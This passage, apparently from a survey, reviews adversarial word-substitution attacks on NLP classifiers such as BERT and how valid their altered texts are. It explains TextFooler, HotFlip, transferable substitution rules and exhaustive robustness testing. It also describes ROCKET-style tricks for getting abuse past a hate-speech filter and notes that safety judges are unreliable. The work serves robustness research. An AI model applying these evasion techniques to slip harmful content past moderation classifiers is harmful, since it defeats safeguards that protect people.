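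LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's, or 38% overall. Many were errors that people rarely make. Phrases like "can't compares" occurred 328 times in the altered texts and 25 times in the originals. Human judges shown a mix of real and altered short reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

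### What happened when the limits matched human judgement

Morris and colleagues next looked for the minimum similarity at which people would, on average, agree that the meaning was preserved. They chose 0.9 between a word and its replacement, and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences. They report TextFooler's own minimum for words as 0.5, but the paper that introduced TextFooler gives 0.7. They then attacked BERT again, using TextFooler's search with the new limits and the grammar checker.

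| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

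The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed only that limit, success on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing only the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 22.9%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%.

The same experiment also compared the search methods of TextFooler and the genetic attack under equal constraints. On short film reviews, with TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. With the strict constraints, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser constraints. However, the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's.

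The fall doesn't prove that all the lost successes were invalid, because a similarity limit also rejects good synonyms with low scores. The strict results are better read as a cautious estimate of how often BERT fails on acceptable synonyms than as a measure of how many of TextFooler's texts were bad.

### Checking one substitution at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) went further in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They attacked BERT with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to predict which words would fit the gap.

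For each attack, crowdworkers saw 100 substitutions with a few words of context and said on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues counted a substitution as acceptable if its average score was at least 5, "somewhat agree". They called an attack valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable. If v is the share of acceptable substitutions and P(i) is the chance that a successful attack changes i words, the share of valid attacks is roughly

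P(1) × v + P(2) × v² + P(3) × v³ + …

For TextFooler, v was about 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two has a 6% chance, and one that changes three has a 1% chance. Averaging over the number of words that TextFooler actually changed gives a validity rate of about 4% for its successful attacks, compared with about 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they are not, but expect the true share to be even lower, because people are less likely to accept several changes in one sentence than each change alone.

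Hauser and colleagues also found a fault in how TextFooler checks sentence similarity. After each substitution, it compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. When they made it compare with the original and kept the same limits, its success rate fell from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews and from 85% to 25% on news topics.

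In the news data, TextFooler mostly substituted rare words that the training data linked to another topic. The words it replaced had appeared a median of 736 times in BERT's training texts, and their substitutes only 18 times. Of the replaced words, 67% had their highest relative frequency in the correct class, compared with 25% of the substitutes. A model that changes its answer on such words may have a real weakness, but it has more to do with unfamiliar vocabulary than with synonyms. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly chosen substitutes, which exposed it to more of these words, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp fell to 30%.

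### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

A classifier's answer can still be wrong when the text has lost some of its meaning, so the estimate of 96% to 99% doesn't show that almost no attack found a real error. If "a wonderful film" becomes "a wondrous cinema", the meaning has shifted but the review is still positive, and a model that calls it negative has made a mistake.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people a mix of original reviews and successful attacks from nine methods. Each text was at most 50 words long, and participants judged whether it was positive or negative. The table shows their results alongside the ratings of single substitutions. The two studies used different texts and different versions of BERT, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

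| Attack | Source of substitutes | Substitutions that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts that people labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | Language model | 3% | 55.4% |

People labelled 88.8% of the original reviews correctly, so TextFooler's texts were barely harder to label than the originals. On BAE's texts, their accuracy was close to chance. Both "terrible" and "great" fit the gap in "the acting was ___", and the search picks whichever one changes the model's answer.

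Across all nine attacks, people labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people put the remaining 28% in a different class, but people also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points. People found the meaning less clear when more words had changed, but the number of changed words made no measurable difference to their labels. Hauser and colleagues' multiplication therefore describes the loss of meaning much better than the loss of the correct answer.

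Most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews seem to be errors by the model, while a large share of BAE's are not. The TextFooler result is reassuring only for sentiment, because a review usually stays positive through several clumsy substitutions. In natural language inference, swapping "men" for "women" can change the correct answer.

Readers still noticed the tampering. They judged 60% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer, against 21% of the originals.

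### How AdvGLUE filtered its attacks

Wang and colleagues had to deal with invalid texts on a larger scale when they built Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), because a benchmark with wrong answers would make every model look worse than it is. They filtered the output of their automatic attacks in two stages.

A program first removed 60% to 80% of the texts, either because they failed to fool the other target models or because, in attacks on single words, more than 15% of their words had been changed. Five crowdworkers, who had each scored at least 85% in a practice round, then labelled each remaining text. A text was kept only if at least four of the five agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Of the texts the crowdworkers saw, around 30% to 40% were removed because too few workers agreed, and around 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

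The paper's abstract attributes the whole loss to changed meanings and misled annotators, but the program also contributed to it. Even so, people rejected more than half of the perturbations that reached them.

The first stage may have contributed to this. If three accurate models all change their answer on the same text, it may be because the correct answer has changed. Requiring a text to fool several models therefore selects for both shared weaknesses and invalid texts, and only the human check can separate them.

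After both stages, TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences had dropped from 95.4% to 9.0%. Typos fared better. Before filtering, the raters' agreement on these sentences was 0.50 for typos and 0.20 for TextFooler's synonyms, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can usually work out the original word from a typo, but not from a bad synonym.

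### When the similarity model makes the mistake

Human checks are slow, so most attacks use a second model to judge whether a change preserves meaning. Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that this model can also be wrong. In one example, the premise is that two bearded men sit side by side, and the attack changes the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The NLI model correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction, but the Universal Sentence Encoder, which serves as the constraint, still rates the two hypotheses as similar enough. The attack therefore counts the NLI model's correct answer as an error, although only the encoder was wrong.

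Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example. A first-order example fools the model under attack, and the constraint rightly accepts it.

Morris attacked the similarity models directly to measure how often a constraint can fail. The attack replaces words with their antonyms and succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity stays above the limit. A second, ordinary attack swaps synonyms to fool a classifier, with the same similarity model as its constraint. Morris ran both attacks at many limits and plotted the synonym attack's success rate against the antonym attack's. A good constraint allows many synonym attacks at limits that still block antonym attacks. The constraint's score is the area under the curve, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a constraint that does not separate the two attacks scores 0.

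Morris compared the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using BERT's internal representations. The encoder scored higher in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier (0.38 to 0.73, against 0.29 to 0.59 for BERTScore), though by only 0.001 in one of them. Neither model did especially well. The result was surprising because BERTScore had done better than sentence encoders on earlier tests with difficult paraphrases.

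In Yoo and colleagues' comparison of search methods, attacks succeeded much more often with the HowNet search space than with GloVe, but the HowNet space relied on BERTScore alone to preserve meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people correctly labelled only 63.5% of the texts from the particle swarm attack, which also takes its substitutes from HowNet. Part of HowNet's advantage therefore probably comes from producing more invalid texts.

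At any given limit, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, and Morris suggests that most examples found by attacks may be first-order. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it measured how often an attack can force three antonyms past a constraint rather than the share of invalid texts among an ordinary attack's successes. The synonym attack's successes may also include invalid texts, since no person checked them.

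### Language models as judges

Researchers now often use a large language model to check whether altered texts keep their meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to judge whether altered texts were equivalent to the originals, and had two people check 150 random examples. The model's agreement with the two people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 and 0.64, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.63. The model was thus about as reliable as a second person. The low agreement between the people also suggests that "same meaning" has no sharp boundary.

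Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether five label-only attacks had worked by altering the meaning of the texts. On short film reviews, GPT-4o was 91.5% accurate on the original texts, while the attacks scored between 61% and 66% on this check. The gap may exist because the substitutions changed the correct answer, or because they fooled GPT-4o as well as BERT, in which case the altered texts are valid and GPT-4o is wrong. Only human labels could show which explanation is right.

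The second explanation is realistic, because small changes to a text can also sway judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports a case where a minimal change raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10. Judges can also fail after an attack, when they decide whether the model's response counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges against 6,442 human-verified samples. Their accuracy fell to near chance when the attacks, the attacked models or the topics changed, and their mistakes inflated the reported attack success rates. A search that relies on a judge's verdict will keep the judge's mistakes for the same reason that it keeps changes that reverse a text's meaning.

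### Attackers who don't care about grammar

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object that much of this debate has little to do with security. Someone who wants to post abuse past an automatic filter needs to fool the filter and make the abuse understood. The attack can do both even if readers notice the changes and the grammar is terrible.

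Chen and colleagues therefore rank good grammar and small changes below success, low cost and validity (whether the harmful meaning survives). They built an attack called ROCKET from tricks that real users use, such as putting a space inside a word, swapping letters or adding harmless words at the end. The table compares ROCKET with other attacks on a BERT model that detects hateful tweets. All of the attacks use only the model's decision. Human raters scored how well toxic texts kept their meaning, from 0 to 2.

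| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning kept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug (letter changes, stronger setting) | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

In one tweet, PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", while a real attacker would have put a space in the swear word. The synonym attacks also did badly by an attacker's standards, since a message meant as an insult fails if it is no longer insulting, even if it gets past the classifier. None of these methods worked well on every dataset, and on the two spam datasets no attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of texts.

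The objection keeps preserving meaning as a first priority but makes the other three constraints in the scheme by Morris and colleagues (grammar, overlap and non-suspicion) secondary. Chen and colleagues note that success rates are inflated if they include texts that have lost their meaning. They also accept that quality matters more when researchers use altered texts to evaluate or train a model. Not all later attack papers have changed their measures. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests its attack on security tasks that Chen and colleagues collected, but still measures text quality by sentence similarity, fluency and added grammar errors.

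### Checking a rule once

Hand-written rules can also produce wrong labels. Adding "and true is true" does not change the correct label of most NLI pairs, but Wang and colleagues did not use such additions for duplicate question detection, because extra text in one question may change whether the two mean the same thing.

A tester can find such a fault by checking a sample of the rule's outputs instead of every text. If 50 randomly chosen outputs are all valid, the tester can be about 95% confident that no more than 6% of the rule's outputs are invalid, because a rule with a higher rate would produce 50 valid texts less than 5% of the time. The result applies to every model tested, as long as the task and the kind of text stay the same.

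The same check on an attack's candidates would give little protection. In the example with 1,000 reviews, only 5% of the candidates were invalid, but they made up 68% of the texts the attack kept. People have to check the texts after the search has chosen them, and again for each new model, because the attack will find different texts.

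## Semantically equivalent adversarial rules: turning search results into rules

Checking a rule takes much less work than checking every text an attack finds, but someone has to think of the rule first. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses a search to find the rules. The program looks for individual texts that make a model fail, turns the edits that caused those failures into search-and-replace rules, and gives a person a short list to approve. Ribeiro later led the work on CheckList.

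A semantically equivalent adversary is an altered text that keeps the original's meaning but changes the model's answer. A semantically equivalent adversarial rule is an edit that produces such adversaries from many texts.

### Paraphrasing by translation

The program translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and then back into English. The translation models give a probability P(x′|x) that the sentence x comes back as the paraphrase x′. This probability is a poor measure of meaning by itself, because a sentence with many good paraphrases divides the probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide it by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

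S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

Suppose one sentence has ten good paraphrases with a probability of 0.05 each, and another has a single good paraphrase with a probability of 0.40. If the paraphrase model returns the first sentence unchanged with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.40, all eleven paraphrases score 1.

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its score is at least 0.0008, the threshold that best matched crowdworkers' judgements. The program runs the model on the paraphrases until the answer changes or the scores drop below the threshold. This trial-and-error attack needs only the model's answers.

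One of the tested models answers questions about pictures, a task called visual question answering. It answered "pink" when asked "What color is the tray?" but changed its answer to "green" for both "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?"

### From one failure to a flip rate

BiDAF, the reading comprehension model that Jia and Liang had attacked, answered "chum salmon" to the question "What is the oncorhynchus also called?" When the program changed "What is" to "What's", BiDAF answered "keta".

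To turn this failure into rules, the program first finds the shortest run of words that changed, which gives "What is → What's". It also proposes longer versions that include the neighbouring words, such as "What is the → What's the", and more general versions that replace a word with its part of speech, such as "WP is → WP's". The tag WP covers pronouns such as "what" and "who".

The program then applies each candidate rule to every validation question that BiDAF had answered correctly. "WP is → WP's" made 70 of those answers wrong, a flip rate of about 1%. Doubling the question mark made 202 wrong, or about 3%.

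A flip rate combines how often a rule applies with how often it does damage:

flip rate = share of texts the rule changes × share of those texts on which the model then fails.

Nearly every question ends in a question mark, so BiDAF failed on roughly 3% of the questions that the second rule changed. The contraction applies to far fewer questions. If one question in ten contained such a phrase, a flip rate of 1% would mean that BiDAF failed on 10% of the questions that the contraction changed.

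### Choosing a short list

The search produces far more rules than anyone would want to read. The program first drops rules that often change the meaning. A rule r stays only if

E[SemEq(x, r(x))] ≥ 1 − δ,

where r(x) is the text after the change, SemEq is 1 if the score S reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and δ is 0.1. In other words, at least 90% of the rule's outputs must count as equivalent. "What → Which" fails this test because it also produces sentences like "Which is he doing?"

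From the remaining rules, the program picks a set R of at most B rules that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of [S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x))].

SEA is 1 if the altered text is equivalent and changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The sum is larger for rules that cause many failures and stay close to the original wording. Because of the maximum, each text counts only once, however many rules make the model fail on it.

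Suppose rule A causes failures on questions 1 to 4 and rule B on questions 1 to 3, all with a score of 0.8, while rule C causes failures on questions 5 and 6 with a score of 0.5. Rule A is worth 3.2, B 2.4 and C 1.0. Once A is in the set, B adds nothing because A already covers its questions, while C still adds 1.0, so the best pair is A and C.

Finding the best set exactly is impractical when there are many rules, so the program adds the rule with the largest gain at each step. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

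### Rules for pictures and film reviews

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on the visual question answering model and on a sentiment classifier called fastText. The table shows some of the rules the method found.

| Task | Rule | Example of a changed answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | What NOUN → Which NOUN | "Which color is the jet?": gray becomes white | 3.9% |
| Pictures | WP VBZ → WP's | "Who's holding the baby": woman becomes man | 3.3% |
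| Pictures | color → colour | "What colour is the tray?": pink becomes green | 2.2% |
| Pictures | ADV is → ADV's | "Where's the jet?": sky becomes airport | 2.1% |
| Reviews | is → was | "Ray Charles was legendary": positive becomes negative | 4% |
| Reviews | movie → film | "the film pretty much sucked": negative becomes positive | 2% |
| Reviews | film → movie | "Excellent movie": positive becomes negative | 1% |

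Some of these failures have a simple cause, such as the absence of questions beginning with "Which" from the picture model's training data. The two rules for "movie" and "film" suggest that the classifier had learned to treat "film" as a sign of praise and "movie" as a sign of criticism, which few people would think to test by hand.

### The search against human experts

In one experiment, crowdworkers tried to fool the models on 100 correctly answered texts per task, with ten attempts at each. They found a valid failing paraphrase for 34% of the texts in the picture task and 25% in the review task. The program's top suggestion did about as well, at 36% and 26%. When other workers chose the best of its top five suggestions, the rates rose to 45% and 33%. The program found different failures from people because it made small edits, while people reworded whole sentences, such as changing "Where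 is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?"

In a second experiment, 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or NLP wrote their own rules. They could immediately see how many errors each rule caused, and chose up to ten rules per task. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules for each task, and only the first ten they accepted were counted.

| | Pictures | Reviews |
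|---|---|---|
| Correct answers flipped by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Correct answers flipped by the program's accepted rules | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing the program's rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The program's rules caused three to five times as many errors as the experts' rules, and took less of the experts' time. But adding the experts' rules to the program's raised the total by about 1.5 points, roughly half of what the experts' rules achieved alone, so the program's rules had missed about half of the failures the experts found. Both sets of rules were scored on the same data used to choose them, so they may cause fewer errors on new texts.

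The experts' check was also necessary. Every rule had passed the 90% filter, but the experts accepted an average of 17.3 of the 20 rules for reviews and only 8.7 of the 20 for questions about pictures. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?"

### Retraining on the accepted rules

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the rules that at least 20 experts had accepted, four for pictures and 16 for reviews, to the training data. They retrained both models on the original and altered texts together, then applied the same rules to validation texts that the models had got right. The picture model's error rate on these altered texts fell from 12.6% to 1.4%, and the sentiment classifier's fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. Errors on ordinary validation texts changed by about one point, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

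The test used the same rules as the retraining, so the models may only have learned to handle those rules, as BiDAF probably did with AddSent. A fairer test would use accepted rules that were left out of the retraining.

### Rules that work on models the search never queried

Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the weak points of one model at a time. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, wanted rules that would fool almost any model. They trained 63 classifiers on news topics and short film reviews. Sixty were older neural networks that differed in design, depth and how they represented words, and the other three were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT.

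They first measured how well failures transfer between models. They attacked each model, took 500 of the texts that fooled it, and ran them on the other models. The baseline was transfer between two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting values. With PWWS, the attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, transfer was about 29 percentage points below this baseline when one model processed whole words and the other processed letters or word fragments. It was 15 to 20 points below when the models had different network designs, and less than 12 points below when they had different word vectors or numbers of layers. With the genetic attack, these differences came in the same order, but all were under five points.

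Attacking a group of models with different weaknesses is therefore a better way to find general failures than attacking any single model. Yuan and colleagues chose the six models whose combined failures transferred best to the rest, and merged them into one model by averaging their scores.

To extract rules, they replaced each word of each training text with each of its WordNet synonyms. Let g(x; z) be the combined model's score for label z on text x, let x̂ be the text after one replacement, and let y be the correct label. The damage from that replacement is

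[g(x; y) − g(x̂; y)] + Σ over z ≠ y of [g(x̂; z) − g(x; z)].

The first part is the drop in the correct label's score, and the second is the rise in the wrong labels' scores. A rule's value is its average damage over all the training texts that have that label and contain the word. To attack a new text, the program applies the most damaging rules first until it has changed 30% of the words. The program needs the correct label but never runs the target model.

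The table compares these rules with two ordinary attacks. It also includes a simpler set of rules that Yuan and colleagues derived from word counts in the training data, without using any model.

| Method | Average queries, news / reviews | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Reviews, all 63 models | Reviews, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from word counts | 0 / 0 | 39.6% | 19.7% | 79.0% | 45.1% |
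| Rules from six models | 0 / 0 | 69.0% | 33.0% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| PWWS | 176 / 98 | 69.1% | 33.2% | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Genetic attack | 381 / 131 | 82.4% | 65.5% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

On news, the rules succeeded as often as PWWS without querying the target model. The averages somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because the 63 models include the six that produced them, and Yuan and colleagues had chosen those six by how well their failures transferred to the others. A natural language inference test avoided this problem by using three models that had not been used to find the rules. The rules succeeded on 68% to 74% of SNLI pairs, and TextFooler succeeded on 68% to 76% with about 24 queries per pair.

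### What transfer shows about the training data

If very different networks fail on the same substitution, the cause is probably something they share, and these classifiers shared their training texts. The rules from word counts support this explanation. They swap a word that occurs mostly with the correct label for a synonym that occurs mostly with another label. In the film reviews, "flaws" was typical of positive reviews and "flaw" of negative ones, perhaps because critics often forgive a good film "its flaws". A classifier that learns this incidental pattern, whatever its design, will rate a positive review lower when "flaws" becomes "flaw".

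The rules from six models did better, especially on news, so word counts are only part of the explanation. Both kinds of rule did much less damage to BERT, which was trained on a large amount of other text before the reviews.

Some of the transfer may instead come from invalid texts. AdvGLUE ran the same risk by keeping only texts that fooled several models. One rule for positive reviews, for example, replaces "average" with "mediocre", which is more negative. Yuan and colleagues took their synonyms from WordNet and did not report a human check of the rules. They also did not test how often random synonyms would succeed at the same 30% limit, so part of the 79% for word counts may come from changing so many words.

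### Failures that fit no rule

An approved rule has the usual advantages of a rule-based stress test, including that people need to review it only once. But the selection keeps only edits that cause many failures, so it discards a paraphrase that causes an error on only one question, even if that error is valid.

The experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues indicate roughly how many failures are lost when search results are turned into rules. People choosing among the program's suggestions found valid failing paraphrases for 45% of the picture questions and 33% of the reviews. The accepted rules caused failures on about a third as many, 14.2% of the questions and 10.9% of the reviews. This ratio is only approximate because the two experiments used different samples and different checks of meaning. A list longer than ten rules would also recover some of the difference.

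Many failures of newer models seem to be just as specific. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions without changing the task and ran Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on them with the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order and none in all four. A rule based on the wording alone could not have predicted these failures reliably.

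These failures were still partly predictable by other means. In a larger test with six types of rewriting, Hu and colleagues predicted failures from three measurements: the model's margin for the correct answer on the original question, the size of the change in its internal state after the rewrite, and how much that change grew in later layers. They tested the method on questions and types of rewriting that it had not been fitted to. Given one rewrite that caused a failure and one that did not, the method ranked the failure as riskier about 95% of the time for Qwen3-32B, compared with about 87% using the margin alone. Different edits can therefore cause failures for similar reasons even when no search-and-replace rule connects them.

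### Language models that describe failures

A description in ordinary language can cover failures that share no particular words. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for a model's errors and then has a language model describe what they have in common. It starts from benchmark questions and writes new ones, either on topics it has not covered or as close variants of questions it has already tried. The new questions may have different answers from the old ones, so it uses web search and code to work out the correct answer to each.

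The search treats questions as branches of a tree. If v is a branch growing from u, N counts the attempts made from a question so far, and p̂(v) is the share of attempts from v that produced a failure, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

p̂(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v)).

The second term adds more to the score of branches with fewer attempts. With N(u) = 100 and β = 0.5, a branch with 6 failures in 20 attempts scores 0.54, while one with 1 failure in 4 attempts scores 0.79, so the search tries the second branch.

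Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 describes each error, and a clustering program groups errors with similar questions and descriptions. For each larger group, a language model receives a few typical errors and some at the edge of the group. Each error comes with the most similar question that the tested model got right, to keep the language model from describing the weakness too broadly. When GPT-5.2 was the tested model, one group of errors concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy.

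Across five tested models, the share of errors that still belonged to no group ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reporting this share is an advantage over a short list of rules, which doesn't show how many failures it leaves out.

The error rates depend on the search as well as on the tested model. GPT-5.2 failed on 32% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and on 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Human reviewers judged about 6% of the system's reference answers to be wrong. The search will tend to select questions with wrong reference answers, just as attacks select invalid texts.

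A fluent description can also be inaccurate. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested four methods of describing failures on weaknesses they already knew about. They sorted questions by school standard or subject and measured two things for each group:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors,

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

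In a test with 200 errors overall, a group with 40 wrong and 60 right answers has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.67. Stringham and colleagues treated a group as a known weakness if its error ratio was at least 0.5. On school mathematics, GPT-4o had one such group, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which covered 37.6%.

They then scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known weaknesses, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). A description that scored 4 usually had enough detail to be useful, but one that scored 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 3.9 on school mathematics. One method that clustered the questions first never scored above 3.25 on any test, and another ranged from 1.7 to 4.5.

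Even when a description of a model's behavior is good, people have to judge which questions it covers. In a study with 20 people, 18 became better at predicting when GPT-3.5 Turbo would fail after reading descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses. But on questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. A rule such as "What is → What's" doesn't require this judgment, since a program can find every text it applies to.

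## Programmable transformations: testing every text the rules allow

A program that can find every text a rule applies to can also generate every text that a set of rules allows. If there are few enough of these texts, the tester can run the model on all of them and find every failure that the rules allow. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) designed a small language for writing such rules and tested models on every resulting text. By comparison, the well-known attack HotFlip missed 23% to 71% of the inputs that a model got wrong after some allowed change.

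### Rules as pairs

In this language, a transformation is a pair (φ, f). The first part, φ, describes the pieces of text that the rule applies to, and the second part, f, lists what may replace them. A full set of rules has the form

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)},

where the program may use transformation Tᵢ at most δᵢ times in one text.

Take the sentence "This house is nice" and two transformations. One applies to the word "nice" and may replace it with "enjoyable" or "pleasant". The other applies to any two neighbouring vowels and swaps them. If the program may use each of them once, the rules allow six texts:

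- This house is nice
- This house is enjoyable
- This house is pleasant
- This huose is nice
- This huose is enjoyable
- This huose is pleasant

There are two options for "house" and three for "nice", which gives 2 × 3 = 6 texts. The list includes the original because the limits are maximums, and it leaves out "plaesant" because two transformations may not change the same piece of text.

Transformations can also change the length of a text. A rule that deletes up to two common words can turn "They are at school" into "They at school", "They are school" or "They school".

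Like a stress test, this method runs every model on the same texts, and the tester knows the number of queries in advance. But it counts failures as an attack does, so a model that fails only on "This huose is pleasant" gets no credit for the original sentence. The resulting score, called exhaustive accuracy, is the model's worst-case accuracy over every text the rules allow.

The result is exact for the given rules, but it also reflects every mistake in them, and one bad synonym is enough to make a model fail an input. Zhang and colleagues took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and report no human check of the altered texts. In one film review, their rules turned "a dream cast" into "a dreaming casting", and the model's answer changed from positive to negative.

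### How HotFlip chooses a change

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced an attack that uses gradients to find damaging changes of single letters. The model receives each letter as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the actual letter and 0 everywhere else. Replacing letter a with letter b moves the 1 from one entry to another. If J is the model's error, the change in error is roughly

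∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two letters at that position. One run of the model and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible replacement. In one news text, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

To combine several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, recomputing the gradient after each change. With a beam of width b and r changes, this takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Running the model on every possible replacement instead would take about b × r × L × V forward passes, where L is the length of the text and V is the size of the alphabet. For a beam width of 10, five changes, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while trying every replacement needs about 700,000 forward passes.

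Like other gradient estimates, these can be wrong. The beam search can also drop a change that looks weak alone but would do damage when combined with a later one.

### What HotFlip missed

Zhang and colleagues tested small neural networks on two datasets. SST2 contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. In the table, an input is vulnerable if the model classifies the original correctly but misclassifies at least one text that the rules allow. The last column can be calculated from the three accuracies.

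| Dataset and permitted changes | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exhaustive accuracy | Vulnerable inputs that HotFlip missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: one swap of neighbouring letters, one adjacent-key typo | 77.0% | 36.5% | 23.0% | 25% |
| AG News: two swaps, two adjacent-key typos | 87.5% | 71.5% | 60.1% | 42% |
| AG News: two inserted letters, two adjacent-key typos | 87.5% | 79.1% | 59.0% | 71% |
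| SST2: two duplicated words, two synonyms | 82.4% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 23% |

On SST2 with one swap and one typo, the model gets 54.0% of all inputs right as written but wrong after an allowed change, and HotFlip found such failures for 40.5%. HotFlip missed the largest shares of failures, between 49% and 71%, when the rules allowed deleting or inserting letters. One possible reason is that an insertion shifts the letters after it, so HotFlip has to treat it as a series of replacements and add up their estimated effects.

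Some of the missed failures were very simple. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) looked at the review "you've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 altered versions with up to three adjacent-key typos. Changing "seen" to "sern" changed the model's answer from negative to positive, but HotFlip did not find this typo. In another review, HotFlip missed that replacing "provides" with "gives" changed the answer.

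A better attack can close most of this gap when few changes are allowed. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) let an attack insert, delete or replace any one character. They compared an attack called Charmer with a test of every permitted text, on four datasets with three kinds of model each. In all twelve cases, accuracy under Charmer was within 0.2 points of accuracy under the exhaustive test. A single edit is the easiest case for a search, whereas HotFlip had to combine up to four changes in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests. Researchers can also use exhaustive testing to measure how much an attack misses on small sets of texts before they rely on it for large ones.

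### Where enumeration stops

Suppose a text has m letters that can each change to one neighbour on the keyboard, and the rules allow up to δ typos. The number of texts is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, δ),

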